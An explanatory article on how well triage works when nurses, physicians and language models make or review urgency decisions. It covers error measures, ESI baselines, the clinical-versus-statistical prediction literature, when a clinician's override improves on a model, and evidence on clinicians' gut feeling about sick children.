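# Human clinical judgment and automated triage: where physicians add value over language models

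## What triage is and how its errors are counted

Triage is deciding how urgently a person needs care and in what setting. The resulting recommendation, called the disposition, may be to stay at home, book a visit, see a clinician within a day or two, or go to the emergency department now. Nurses make most of these decisions in hospitals and on telephone lines, and physicians make some. Sick people make an initial decision themselves when they consider whether to call anyone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make or suggest triage decisions too, both for people who type their symptoms into a chatbot at home and for clinics where a nurse or physician approves the decision.

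Home use is already common. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, 2026) reports that 25% of more than 5,500 US adults surveyed in late 2025 had used an AI tool for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 58% had asked about physical symptoms and 14% said the answer led them to skip a visit.

Whether a clinician adds anything to a model's judgment depends on how often each errs, in which direction, and on which patients. These errors are hard to count because nobody has an undisputed list of right answers.

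### At home, on the telephone, in the emergency department

Triage has the least information when the patient is at home. Nobody looks at them or takes their pulse, and the tool they consult gets only what they think to type. Until recently that tool was usually a symptom checker, a fixed tree of questions with rules at the end. In England people also send written requests to their general practice through online forms. They sent 8.3 million in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026). Software increasingly sorts these requests before any clinician reads them.

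A professional doing triage by telephone can ask follow-up questions and hear how the caller breathes. In most countries, nurses with decision-support software do this work outside office hours. Denmark has run two systems side by side, and *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compared them using 1,294 recorded calls from late 2016. In the Central Denmark Region, general practitioners (GPs) answered calls without software and took just under three minutes per call. Nurses in the Capital Region were required to use software, took nearly five minutes per call, and could pass a call to a physician. Physicians from various specialities answered other calls there directly.

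In an emergency department, triage is done in person, and the decision is mostly about who goes first when there are more patients than beds and staff. A triage nurse usually decides, but physicians do so at the university hospital in Thessaloniki described in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026).

Most emergency departments use a five-level scale. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a time within which a physician should see the patient. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of US departments use, sets no such times. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse works through four questions in order:

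1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? If so, level 1. An unresponsive patient belongs here, and so does one in severe respiratory distress.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource and an X-ray as another; tablets and crutches count as none.
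4. Are the vital signs worrying? An adult pulse above 100 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

The second question carries most of the risk, and there is no formula for answering it. The handbook calls for nurses with both emergency and triage experience to answer it, and cites research that puts their accuracy at this step at about 43%. The third question forecasts workload. If a nurse expects a stable patient to need one test and the patient has two, that counts as an error on the scale, though perhaps nobody was at risk.

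### Under-triage, over-triage and the answer key

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, such as telling a man with a heart attack that he can book a visit for next week. This delays his treatment. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs, such as sending a woman with a common cold to the emergency department. This wastes time and money and crowds the waiting room, which can delay care for patients with emergencies.

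A triager can nearly always reduce under-triage by accepting more over-triage, or the reverse. On the Danish lines, GPs under-triaged 7.3% of calls to a clinically relevant degree and nurses only 3.7%, but the nurses over-triaged 9.1% against the GPs' 4.3%. The size of the trade-off can vary a great deal. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* applied a Swedish model that predicts severe injury at the scene of an accident to Norwegian trauma records, in which existing practice had under-triaged 56.0% and over-triaged 30.6%. With the model set to allow about 35% over-triage, under-triage fell to 16.8%, but lowering it further to 5.0% raised over-triage to 61.0%. Readers can therefore learn very little about how good a triager is from the under-triage rate alone.

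Both errors are measured against a reference standard, which is the answer counted as correct in a study. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to see a GP tomorrow and a nurse would have said the same, but the patient is in intensive care that night. The advice is correct if the standard is the nurse's judgment, but under-triage if the standard is the patient's outcome.

Studies differ in both their reference standards and their definitions of error. Alamoudi and colleagues found four real-world studies of patient-facing triage tools in primary care, all of rule-based tools, with four different reference standards: a nurse's assessment, a physician's, a telephone nurse's, and whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours. A Finnish symptom checker matched the nurse's exact category only 53.7% of the time and chose a less urgent one in 17.2% of cases. It was still rated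 97.6% "safe" because the study called an answer unsafe only if it sent someone the nurse considered urgent to non-urgent care or self-care. A Canadian study counted under-triage only where the miss could have caused harm, and reported a rate of 2%. Because the definitions differ, comparing 17.2% with 2% does not show that the Canadian tool was safer.

Clinicians who decide the correct triage answers bring their own biases. Graversen and colleagues had 24 physicians rate the Danish calls, with the caller's and the professional's identity bleeped out, and still found that assessors rated triage by their own type of colleague slightly more favorably. The panel included no nurses, so nurses' triage could not benefit from the same leniency. The researchers adjusted for this bias, but most studies with one or two expert raters cannot detect it.

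### Weighted kappa

Many studies of language models summarise agreement with clinicians in one number, weighted kappa. The plain percentage of matching answers flatters anyone who guesses the commonest answer: where 61% of patients get level 3, a rater who writes 3 on every chart is "61% accurate". Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and that lazy rater scores 0. Perfect agreement scores 1. The weighted version also takes account of how far apart two answers are. In its usual, quadratic form it is

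$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where *O* is the share of patients who got level *i* from one rater and level *j* from the other, and *E* is the share one would expect if the two raters' labels had nothing to do with each other. If a physician says level 1 and a nurse says level 2, the penalty is 1. If the nurse says level 5, it is 16.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared the ESI levels nurses assigned to 1,505 children with those physicians assigned, which served as the reference standard. No child was at level 1.

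| Nurse's level | Physician: 2 | Physician: 3 | Physician: 4 | Physician: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 62 | 160 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 19 | 285 | 298 | 276 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 293 |

Nurse and physician matched exactly on 799 children, or 53%. The average squared disagreement comes to 0.52, chance alone would give 1.54, and so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.52/1.54, about 0.66. On the bands that Nedos and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. So this is substantial agreement. Now look at the first column. Physicians put 129 children at level 2, the most urgent group in the table, and nurses put 81 of those 129 lower. Of those 81 misses, 19 were by two levels and the other 62 by one, which quadratic weighting barely punishes, and kappa is blind to direction anyway. (The paper's text gives the nurses' under-triage as 34.5%. The cells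 of its table add up to 411 children, which is 27.3%.)

A model's kappa of 0.5 might be poor or ordinary, depending on how clinicians score on the same cases, because clinicians also disagree with one another. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* (2020) cites a range of 0.46 to 0.91 for agreement between people using the ESI. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three expert clinicians had high scores, between 0.887 and 0.943, against the reference labels of 50 simulated nurse–patient conversations.

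### Agreeing with a clinician and being right about the patient

If a study treats the nurse's triage label as the correct answer, a model can at best tie with the nurse. Whenever the model is right about a patient and the nurse is wrong, the study counts an error against the model. This biases comparisons between clinicians and models in the clinicians' favor. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own main standard, a consensus of expert nurses, and adds a second standard based on how severe each patient's clinical course turned out to be.

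Triage errors can also be counted by comparing triage decisions with patient outcomes. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and measured how often the ESI had flagged those who died soon afterwards or went to intensive care. It flagged about 82% of each group and missed roughly one in five. The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes are stand-ins, since there is no generally accepted standard for "needed urgent treatment at the time of triage".

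Outcomes used as stand-ins for urgency can make a patient seem less or more urgent than they were at triage. A patient in anaphylaxis is a textbook level 1 but may go home the same day after good treatment, which is why the Emergency Nurses Association warns nurses not to lower the level because discharge is likely. A patient can also be stable at the desk and collapse three hours later in a way no triager could have predicted. The worst stand-in is an outcome that depends on what the patient chose to do. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a study that used emergency attendance as its standard, in which 53% of the people whom the tool directed to emergency care had not gone within 48 hours. They may not have needed emergency care, or they may have needed it and stayed home.

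Patients at the same triage level also differ in risk by age. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 emergency stays at one US academic centre and found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same level. A model that reproduced the nurses' labels perfectly would also reproduce this difference in risk.

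### How often emergency nurses get it wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest human baseline. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses decided which events during a visit would indicate that the triage level assigned on arrival was wrong. Under their rules, a level 3 patient who later needed a critical intervention counts as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counts as over-triaged. The rules agreed with clinician reviewers 96% of the time in a manual check of 200 records. The team then applied the rules to 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020.

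Nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. The under-triage rate looks low because it is a share of all visits, and most emergency department patients are not critically ill. Among patients with high-acuity needs, nurses assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2, so about a third went into the middle or lower levels. They assigned some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs to level 4 and some patients with septic shock to level 3.

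Some of these errors are apparent only in hindsight, because the nurse had a few minutes to decide and the rules use what the hospital learned over the following hours. The researchers themselves class only about a third of the under-triage as meaningful, which is roughly 1% of all visits. About half of the level 3 patients who received a critical drug got concentrated glucose, the treatment for low blood sugar, and some of them may well have been fine when the nurse saw them. Other patterns are harder to excuse. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment, and under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

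*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined whether under-triage was associated with delays in care for 5,929 patients from the same hospitals and years who had a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them, including patients placed at level 2 who belonged at level 1. Among patients with an aortic tear, those who were under-triaged had a scan ordered 8.9 minutes later and stayed in the department 64 minutes longer before transfer or admission. For brain bleeds, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later. For heart attacks there was no meaningful delay, probably because every department had a rule that nurses get a rapid electrocardiogram for such patients whatever their triage level. A good safeguard after triage can make an error nearly harmless,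 but a person using a chatbot at home has no such safeguard unless they arrange one themselves.

The same paper cites an earlier estimate that two in three children's visits were mis-triaged. All these Kaiser figures concern version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023, so they are a baseline for how nurses performed then, on that scale. They still show that a model doesn't have to be close to perfect to match current practice.

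### Ten thousand people with symptoms

The denominator problem gets sharper outside the hospital, where emergencies are rarer. All the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose 10,000 people ask about their symptoms and 2% of them, 200 people, need emergency care. The triager under-triages 10% of the emergencies and over-triages 20% of everyone else. Then 20 people with an emergency wrongly hear that they can wait, and 1,960 people go in needlessly. Keep the triager exactly as good and change only who is asking:

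| Share needing emergency care | Emergencies | Wrongly told to wait | Sent in needlessly | Emergencies among those told to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 5 | 1,990 | 1 in 1,593 |
| 2% | 200 | 20 | 1,960 | 1 in 393 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 1 in 73 |

Dangerous errors rise twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, while needless trips fall by a tenth. "You can wait" is also much less reliable advice in the bottom row, even though the triager's error rates are the same. A tool that seems tolerable in a mostly healthy population could do serious harm among people sick enough to call an out-of-hours line.

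In the 2% row, one could correctly report the under-triage as 10% of emergencies or as 0.2% of everyone. If someone makes the triager more cautious, so that it under-triages 5% of emergencies and over-triages 30% of the rest, it catches ten more emergencies but sends in 980 more people who did not need to go, or 98 for each additional emergency caught. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed cases would have been and how full the emergency department is, neither of which is included in an accuracy score.

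### Who stands between the model and the patient

The effect of an error also depends on whether anyone can catch it. Language models are used in triage in three arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

In the first, the patient uses the chatbot without a clinician. The patient describes the problem, reads the answer and acts on it or doesn't, and only their own doubt can catch an error. When the model under-triages, the result can be false reassurance, in which the patient is wrongly told that symptoms are harmless or can wait. This can lead to displaced care-seeking, in which the patient puts off or drops a visit they would otherwise have made.

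In AI intake with clinician approval, the software questions the patient, writes a summary and proposes a disposition, which a clinician approves or changes before it takes effect. The clinician can override the model, but may know the patient only through the answers the software collected, and a symptom such as a stiff neck will be missing from the summary if the software never asked about it.

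A clinician who receives an AI suggestion is, in theory, in a stronger position. A triage nurse sees the patient and forms a view, and also sees the level the model assigned, so there are two judgments, one of them based on direct observation. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice that one would not have reached alone, can cancel this advantage entirely. The size of the bias depends on details such as whether the nurse commits to a level before seeing the model's.

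## When a second judge improves on the first

Combining a nurse's judgment with a model's may not improve on using just one of them. Psychologists have argued over a version of this question since the 1950s, and most of their evidence went against the human expert.

### The formula and the broken leg

In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgment, while in statistical prediction, a formula with fixed weights combines the same facts. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, he first had to argue against a range of objections to the idea that choosing between the two methods was a real problem.

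Formulas predicted at least as well as experts in all of the roughly 20 comparisons that existed in 1954, and in almost all of the 136 studies collected by 1996, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. So in more than half of the studies, the experts came close to the formula, tied with it or beat it.

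Meehl himself supplied the best argument for clinicians over formulas. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he broke his leg this morning, you would be right to ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because too few people in any sample have one to estimate how much weight it should get. A clinician who knows such a fact can predict better than a formula that is more accurate on average.

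But a broken leg is an unusually good reason to override, because the injury is certain and its effect on the evening's plans is obvious. Most of a clinician's reasons are weaker. "He doesn't look that ill to me" may reflect something real about the patient, or it may come from having just seen nine other patients, and the clinician can't easily tell which.

The old results compare two ways of combining the same facts, so we shouldn't use them to judge language models. In that literature, people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. In triage, the clinician often collects the information, for instance by choosing what to ask a caller next.

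Researchers fitted the weights in Meehl's formulas to recorded outcomes, and identical facts always produced identical answers. A language model, by contrast, learns mostly from text, and its answer can change when someone rewords the question, so it may share some of the inconsistency that made human judges less accurate than the formulas. But it has no fixed list of inputs. If somebody types that the professor broke his leg, the model can take this into account, so a clinician's knowledge of such exceptional facts is an advantage only when nobody has typed them in.

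Finally, most of the old studies compared an expert with a formula. A clinic that puts a nurse in charge of a model's output needs to know instead whether the nurse and the model together make fewer errors than the model alone.

### What a reviewer has to get right

A reviewer is well placed to improve on a model when three conditions hold. First, the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Second, the reviewer and the model make errors on different patients. If both miss heart attacks in women who report nausea but no chest pain, review does not help those women. Third, the reviewer can tell when to override the model. If a nurse disagrees with the model about 100 patients, is right about 50 of them, and overrides the model on all 100, the number of errors does not change.

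One can put the three together in a short calculation. Say the model errs on a share *e* of patients. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, and spoils a share *f* of the answers that were right. Two kinds of error remain at the end: the model's errors that the reviewer left alone, *e*(1 − *d*), and the new ones that the reviewer made, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

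This is lower than *e* only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more answers than they spoil.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but spoils 4% of its right answers. Among 1,000 patients, the reviewer fixes 30 of the model's 50 errors but spoils 38 of its 950 right answers, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%. If the reviewer spoiled only 1% of right answers, the rate would fall to 2.95%. The 4% reviewer, with no change in skill, would still improve on a poorer model that errs on 20% of patients, lowering the rate from 20% to 11.2%.

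The reason is that a better model leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Rearranging the condition gives *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is a demand on how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones:

| Model's error rate | The reviewer must be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one by a factor of | Right answers a reviewer with *d* = 60% can spoil before review does harm |
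|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

Holding *d* at 60% in every row of the table favors the reviewer. The errors that remain in a very good model may well be the cases that clinicians also find hard, which would lower *d*. Automation bias, which trials have measured directly, also lowers *d*.

So far every error has counted the same, and in triage it shouldn't. Let one under-triage count for as much as *w* over-triages. Review then helps if

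$$w\,(U_{\text{removed}} - U_{\text{added}}) + (O_{\text{removed}} - O_{\text{added}}) > 0$$

where *U* and *O* are numbers of under-triaged and over-triaged patients. Return to the reviewer who fixed 30 answers and spoiled 38. If the 30 were emergencies that the model had told to wait, and the 38 are people who now go in for nothing, review is worthwhile as soon as *w* exceeds 38/30, or about 1.3. Hardly anyone would set it lower than that. So a reviewer who raises the error rate may still be worth having.

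The opposite can also happen. Suppose the model that errs on 20% of patients makes only over-triage errors. Among 1,000 patients, the reviewer cancels 120 needless referrals but also tells 32 people who needed urgent care that they can wait. Accuracy improves because total errors fall from 200 to 112, but the review has done harm if an under-triage counts for more than 3.75 over-triages. An evaluation of clinician oversight that measures only the accuracy of the final answer can't distinguish these situations.

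### A test for whether physicians know something the algorithm doesn't

Measuring *d* and *f* requires a study that records the model's answer, the clinician's answer and a reliable correct answer for each patient. Ordinary hospital records can answer the more limited question of whether clinicians use any information that the algorithm does not get.

A physician who is less accurate than an algorithm may still have information that would improve the algorithm's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small model. A patient's true risk is *X* + *U*, where *X* is in the record and *U* is something only the physician can perceive. The algorithm predicts *X* exactly. The physician notices both but registers only whether each raises or lowers the risk, as +1 or −1, and adds the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *X* is 4 or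 −4 and *U* is 1 or −1. For a patient with *X* = 4 and *U* = 1, the true risk is 5, the algorithm's answer is 4 and the physician's is 2. For a patient with *X* = 4 and *U* = −1, the true risk is 3, the algorithm's answer is still 4 and the physician's is 0. The algorithm is always off by 1 and the physician always by 3. Yet the physician correctly ranks these two patients, to whom the algorithm gives the same number, and the two answers together are enough to work out the true risk exactly.

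Alur and colleagues used the statistical test to look for this pattern in physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalise 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the gut. The patients came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard nine-item checklist scored from 0 to 23 that includes blood pressure, pulse, hemoglobin, fainting and black stools. Guidelines allow physicians to send home patients who score 0 or 1. The researchers counted hospitalisation as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back to be admitted within 30 days.

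The test goes as follows.

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine items. No algorithm that uses only these items can tell the two apart, however sophisticated it is.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the physicians' decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

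If the physicians relied only on the nine items, plus noise, swapping makes no difference on average and the real decisions will look like any of the shuffled sets. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that once you know the nine items *X*, the physician's decision *Ŷ* carries no further information about the outcome *Y*. If swapping nearly always makes things worse, the physicians knew something else.

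A swap can change the number of errors only if one patient in the pair went into hospital and the other turned out fine. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Chance alone would produce about 22 of each. The probability of a result this lopsided without extra information is below 0.001.

This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something, but not that they knew a great deal. Shuffling the decisions in those 1,000 pairs would add an average of 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. With 100 pairs, the result was 5 against 1, which was not statistically significant.

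Nor does the test show that physicians make better decisions overall. On these patients a simple cut-off on the score arguably did better:

| Who goes into hospital | Share hospitalised | Patients with a bad outcome who were hospitalised | Other patients correctly sent home | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
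| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Physicians missed about 1% of the patients who had a bad outcome, but did so by admitting three quarters of those who didn't. With a cut-off above 1, the score would have missed 2% and sent noticeably more people home. The rule in the last row has the highest accuracy but is the most dangerous in the table, because it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome.

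The test leaves two other questions open. The first is whether physicians have information that a language model would lack. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which a physician might ask about, but which the score leaves out. A language model could get this from the patient's medication list, if the list is complete. Physicians who have more information than the nine checklist items do not necessarily have more than a language model with the whole record. The second question is how much the decision itself affects the outcome, which the researchers concede their method ignores. Hospitalised patients are within reach of a specialist who can perform an urgent procedure, and this alone could make the physicians appear to have foreseen the outcome. The problem is reduced because the specialist has a separate role and because patients who came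 back are counted, but it probably remains.

### Which patients benefit from a second opinion

A clinic would like to know which patients to call a physician for, as well as whether physicians add something on average. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients to study this question but had too little data. Even with only nine items describing each patient, the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups of identical cases, most with just a handful of members, which is too few to say much about a physician's skill.

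They therefore grouped patients more coarsely, by total score. For most scores, physicians' decisions still predicted which patients with the same score would do badly. This was true for high scores (6 to 11) and for scores just above and below a cut-off of 2, where a second opinion would be most welcome. The team then replaced the score with a family of simple decision trees, which sort patients with at most three successive yes-or-no questions. The physicians' decisions still added predictive information that none of these trees could reproduce.

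Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give the general version. A group of cases *S* is indistinguishable to a family of algorithms if, within the group, none of the algorithms' predictions has more than a weak relation to the outcome:

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every algorithm } f \text{ in the family}$$

The remedy is to replace the algorithms within that group with a simple prediction fitted from the human's judgment. Its mean squared error is provably lower than that of every algorithm in the family by at least 4·Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*, with the covariance taken inside the group. If the human's judgment is unrelated to the outcome there, the fitted weight is zero and the human has no influence on those cases. This formally answers the question of when to override, but it requires past cases with known outcomes.

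One study tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition and three radiologists. They looked for a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists counted as the truth. Over all 500 images, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive reading for 148 of the patients (29.6%), and the radiologists could pick out some of the false alarms among them. The radiologists saw only the same images as the algorithms, so their advantage came from making different errors.

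The size of that advantage depends on the measure. The paper uses a correlation measure on which the algorithms score zero in this group because they give every patient the same answer. The reported percentages fit 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. On those numbers, the algorithms made 42 errors, all false alarms. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of those 42 patients but missed 17 of the 106 collapses, for 41 errors. The other two radiologists made 41 and 51 errors. In the override formula, the radiologist who cleared 18 had *d* = 43% and *f* = 16%, which is almost exactly break-even. A hospital that let these radiologists overrule the algorithms would have gained almost nothing, and would have done worse if a missed collapse is more harmful than a false alarm.

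A reviewer's opinion can contain useful information and still work poorly as a veto. The proof by Alur and colleagues applies to a system that uses the opinion as one more piece of evidence, with a weight learned from past cases. But most clinics understand clinician oversight to mean that the clinician's opinion overrides the model's whenever the two differ.

The X-ray result is also relevant to checking one chatbot with another. The eight algorithms all agreed, and on about 28% of those patients they were all wrong. Models that learn from similar data are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person. However, a panel of radiologists decided the correct answers in this study, which may favor other radiologists for the same reason that the Danish assessors favored their own profession.

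### What experiments on human–AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured how people and AI systems perform together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Teams gained when the human alone was better than the AI and lost when the AI alone was better. The override formula implies this pattern, because a better AI gives more correct answers that a human can wrongly override.

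That analysis covered mostly older systems, such as classifiers and risk scores, and very few language models. The same researchers have since automated it in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, choose the studies and extract the numbers, this time for generative AI only. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, with *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

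If a clinic relies on nurses, adding a model will probably improve triage. But if it already has a model that outperforms its nurses, letting a nurse override the model may reduce accuracy. The relevant comparison depends on what the clinic would do otherwise, and many papers report only the more favorable one.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the −0.35. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Choosing the better of two measured averages after the fact also sets the baseline a little too high, because the better average partly reflects sampling luck. The experiments cover many kinds of tasks, and results vary greatly between them. Those that give the person and the AI the same text also remove the clinician's best advantage, access to the patient. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated pipeline, and they call this a sanity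 check.

In the 2026 update, combinations of human and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, which fits the older literature on clinical judgment rather well. In triage, this could mean that a nurse examines the patient and records her findings, and the software then combines them with all the other information, instead of the nurse grading an answer the software has already produced. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this is a hypothesis to test in a trial.

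## What clinicians notice that a written description leaves out

A clinician who examines a patient notices things that nobody has written down, such as how the patient looks, breathes and moves, and how worried the relatives seem. Long before language models existed, researchers tested whether this information was useful by asking clinicians to record their impressions and then tracking which patients became seriously ill.

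### Gut feeling about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, followed 3,890 children who saw a GP or community pediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, with an illness that had lasted no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test result or referral, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the history, observation and examination pointed to a serious illness. The doctor also recorded gut feeling, defined as an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Doctors could answer "present", "absent" or "unsure", and the analysis counted "unsure" as present. A panel that did not know these answers later identified 21 children who had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia or meningitis.

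Gut feeling is most useful to know about when it contradicts the clinical impression. Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill:

| Doctor's gut feeling | Later in hospital with a serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 2 | 44 |
| None | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had a gut feeling 25.5 times as often about children who had a serious infection as about those who did not (the likelihood ratio). When they had this feeling, the chance of serious infection was about 1 in 23, up from 1 in 560. But they had it about only two of the six children with a serious infection, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.

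Acting on every gut feeling would have caught 2 missed infections and added 44 false alarms. By the weighting in the previous section, that is worthwhile if one missed infection counts for more than 22 false alarms. A false alarm need not be a great burden either, because the researchers recommend responding to a gut feeling with a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and careful instructions to the parents, with referral only if necessary.

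Doctors in the study had a gut feeling more often when the child was breathing fast, did not laugh, had lost weight or had had convulsions. Temperature made no difference. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when the parents thought this illness was different from earlier ones (95% confidence interval 12 to 107). The estimates for convulsions and reduced consciousness were higher still, but they are very imprecise because so few children had either. All the recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling.

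One child whom doctors did not refer at the first visit was five years old, had been ill for a day and had a temperature of 36.9 °C. The doctor suspected a stomach virus and a cold, but the child was drowsy and did not laugh, and the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong. The final diagnosis was a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

A parent could type nearly everything in that case into a chatbot. They can report that a child has stopped laughing, or that this is not like his other colds, if they know that it matters or the chatbot asks. They can also report their own concern, which was one of the strongest influences on the doctors. It is less certain that parental concern predicts illness well by itself. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* (2019), a literature review, found only one study with original data on the accuracy of parental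 concern, and that was the same Belgian project.

A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), found much weaker support for gut feeling. It analysed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of them, compared with 3% in Belgium, so they probably used the term more broadly. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the rest. Over the next 30 days, 1.8% of the first group and 0.7% of the second were admitted to hospital. After adjusting for other predictors, including wheeze and recession (skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath), the difference almost disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.11 (0.65 to 1.89). Gut feeling was no better a predictor under a definition closer to the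 Belgian one, but the interval of 0.38 to 4.13 is too wide to rule out a strong association.

This is a good reason to doubt that gut feeling adds anything to a careful examination, but not to doubt the examination itself. The clinicians found the wheeze and the chest recession by listening and looking. A clinician who has already recorded both signs may gain nothing from a hunch, but a chatbot that has only a parent's account of a cough may have no information about either sign.

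Experience doesn't seem to make gut feelings more accurate. Senior doctors reported fewer gut feelings than junior ones in a Belgian study, while experienced clinicians reported more in an English one. Neither study found that experienced clinicians' gut feelings were better predictors.

Gut feeling was a weaker signal in a hospital emergency department. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) studied 162 children with fever in Riga, Latvia, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The likelihood ratio for gut feeling was 3.1. For parental concern it was only 1.4, perhaps because most parents who take a child to hospital are already worried. Of the 114 parents whose children had no such infection, 67 also said the illness was different.

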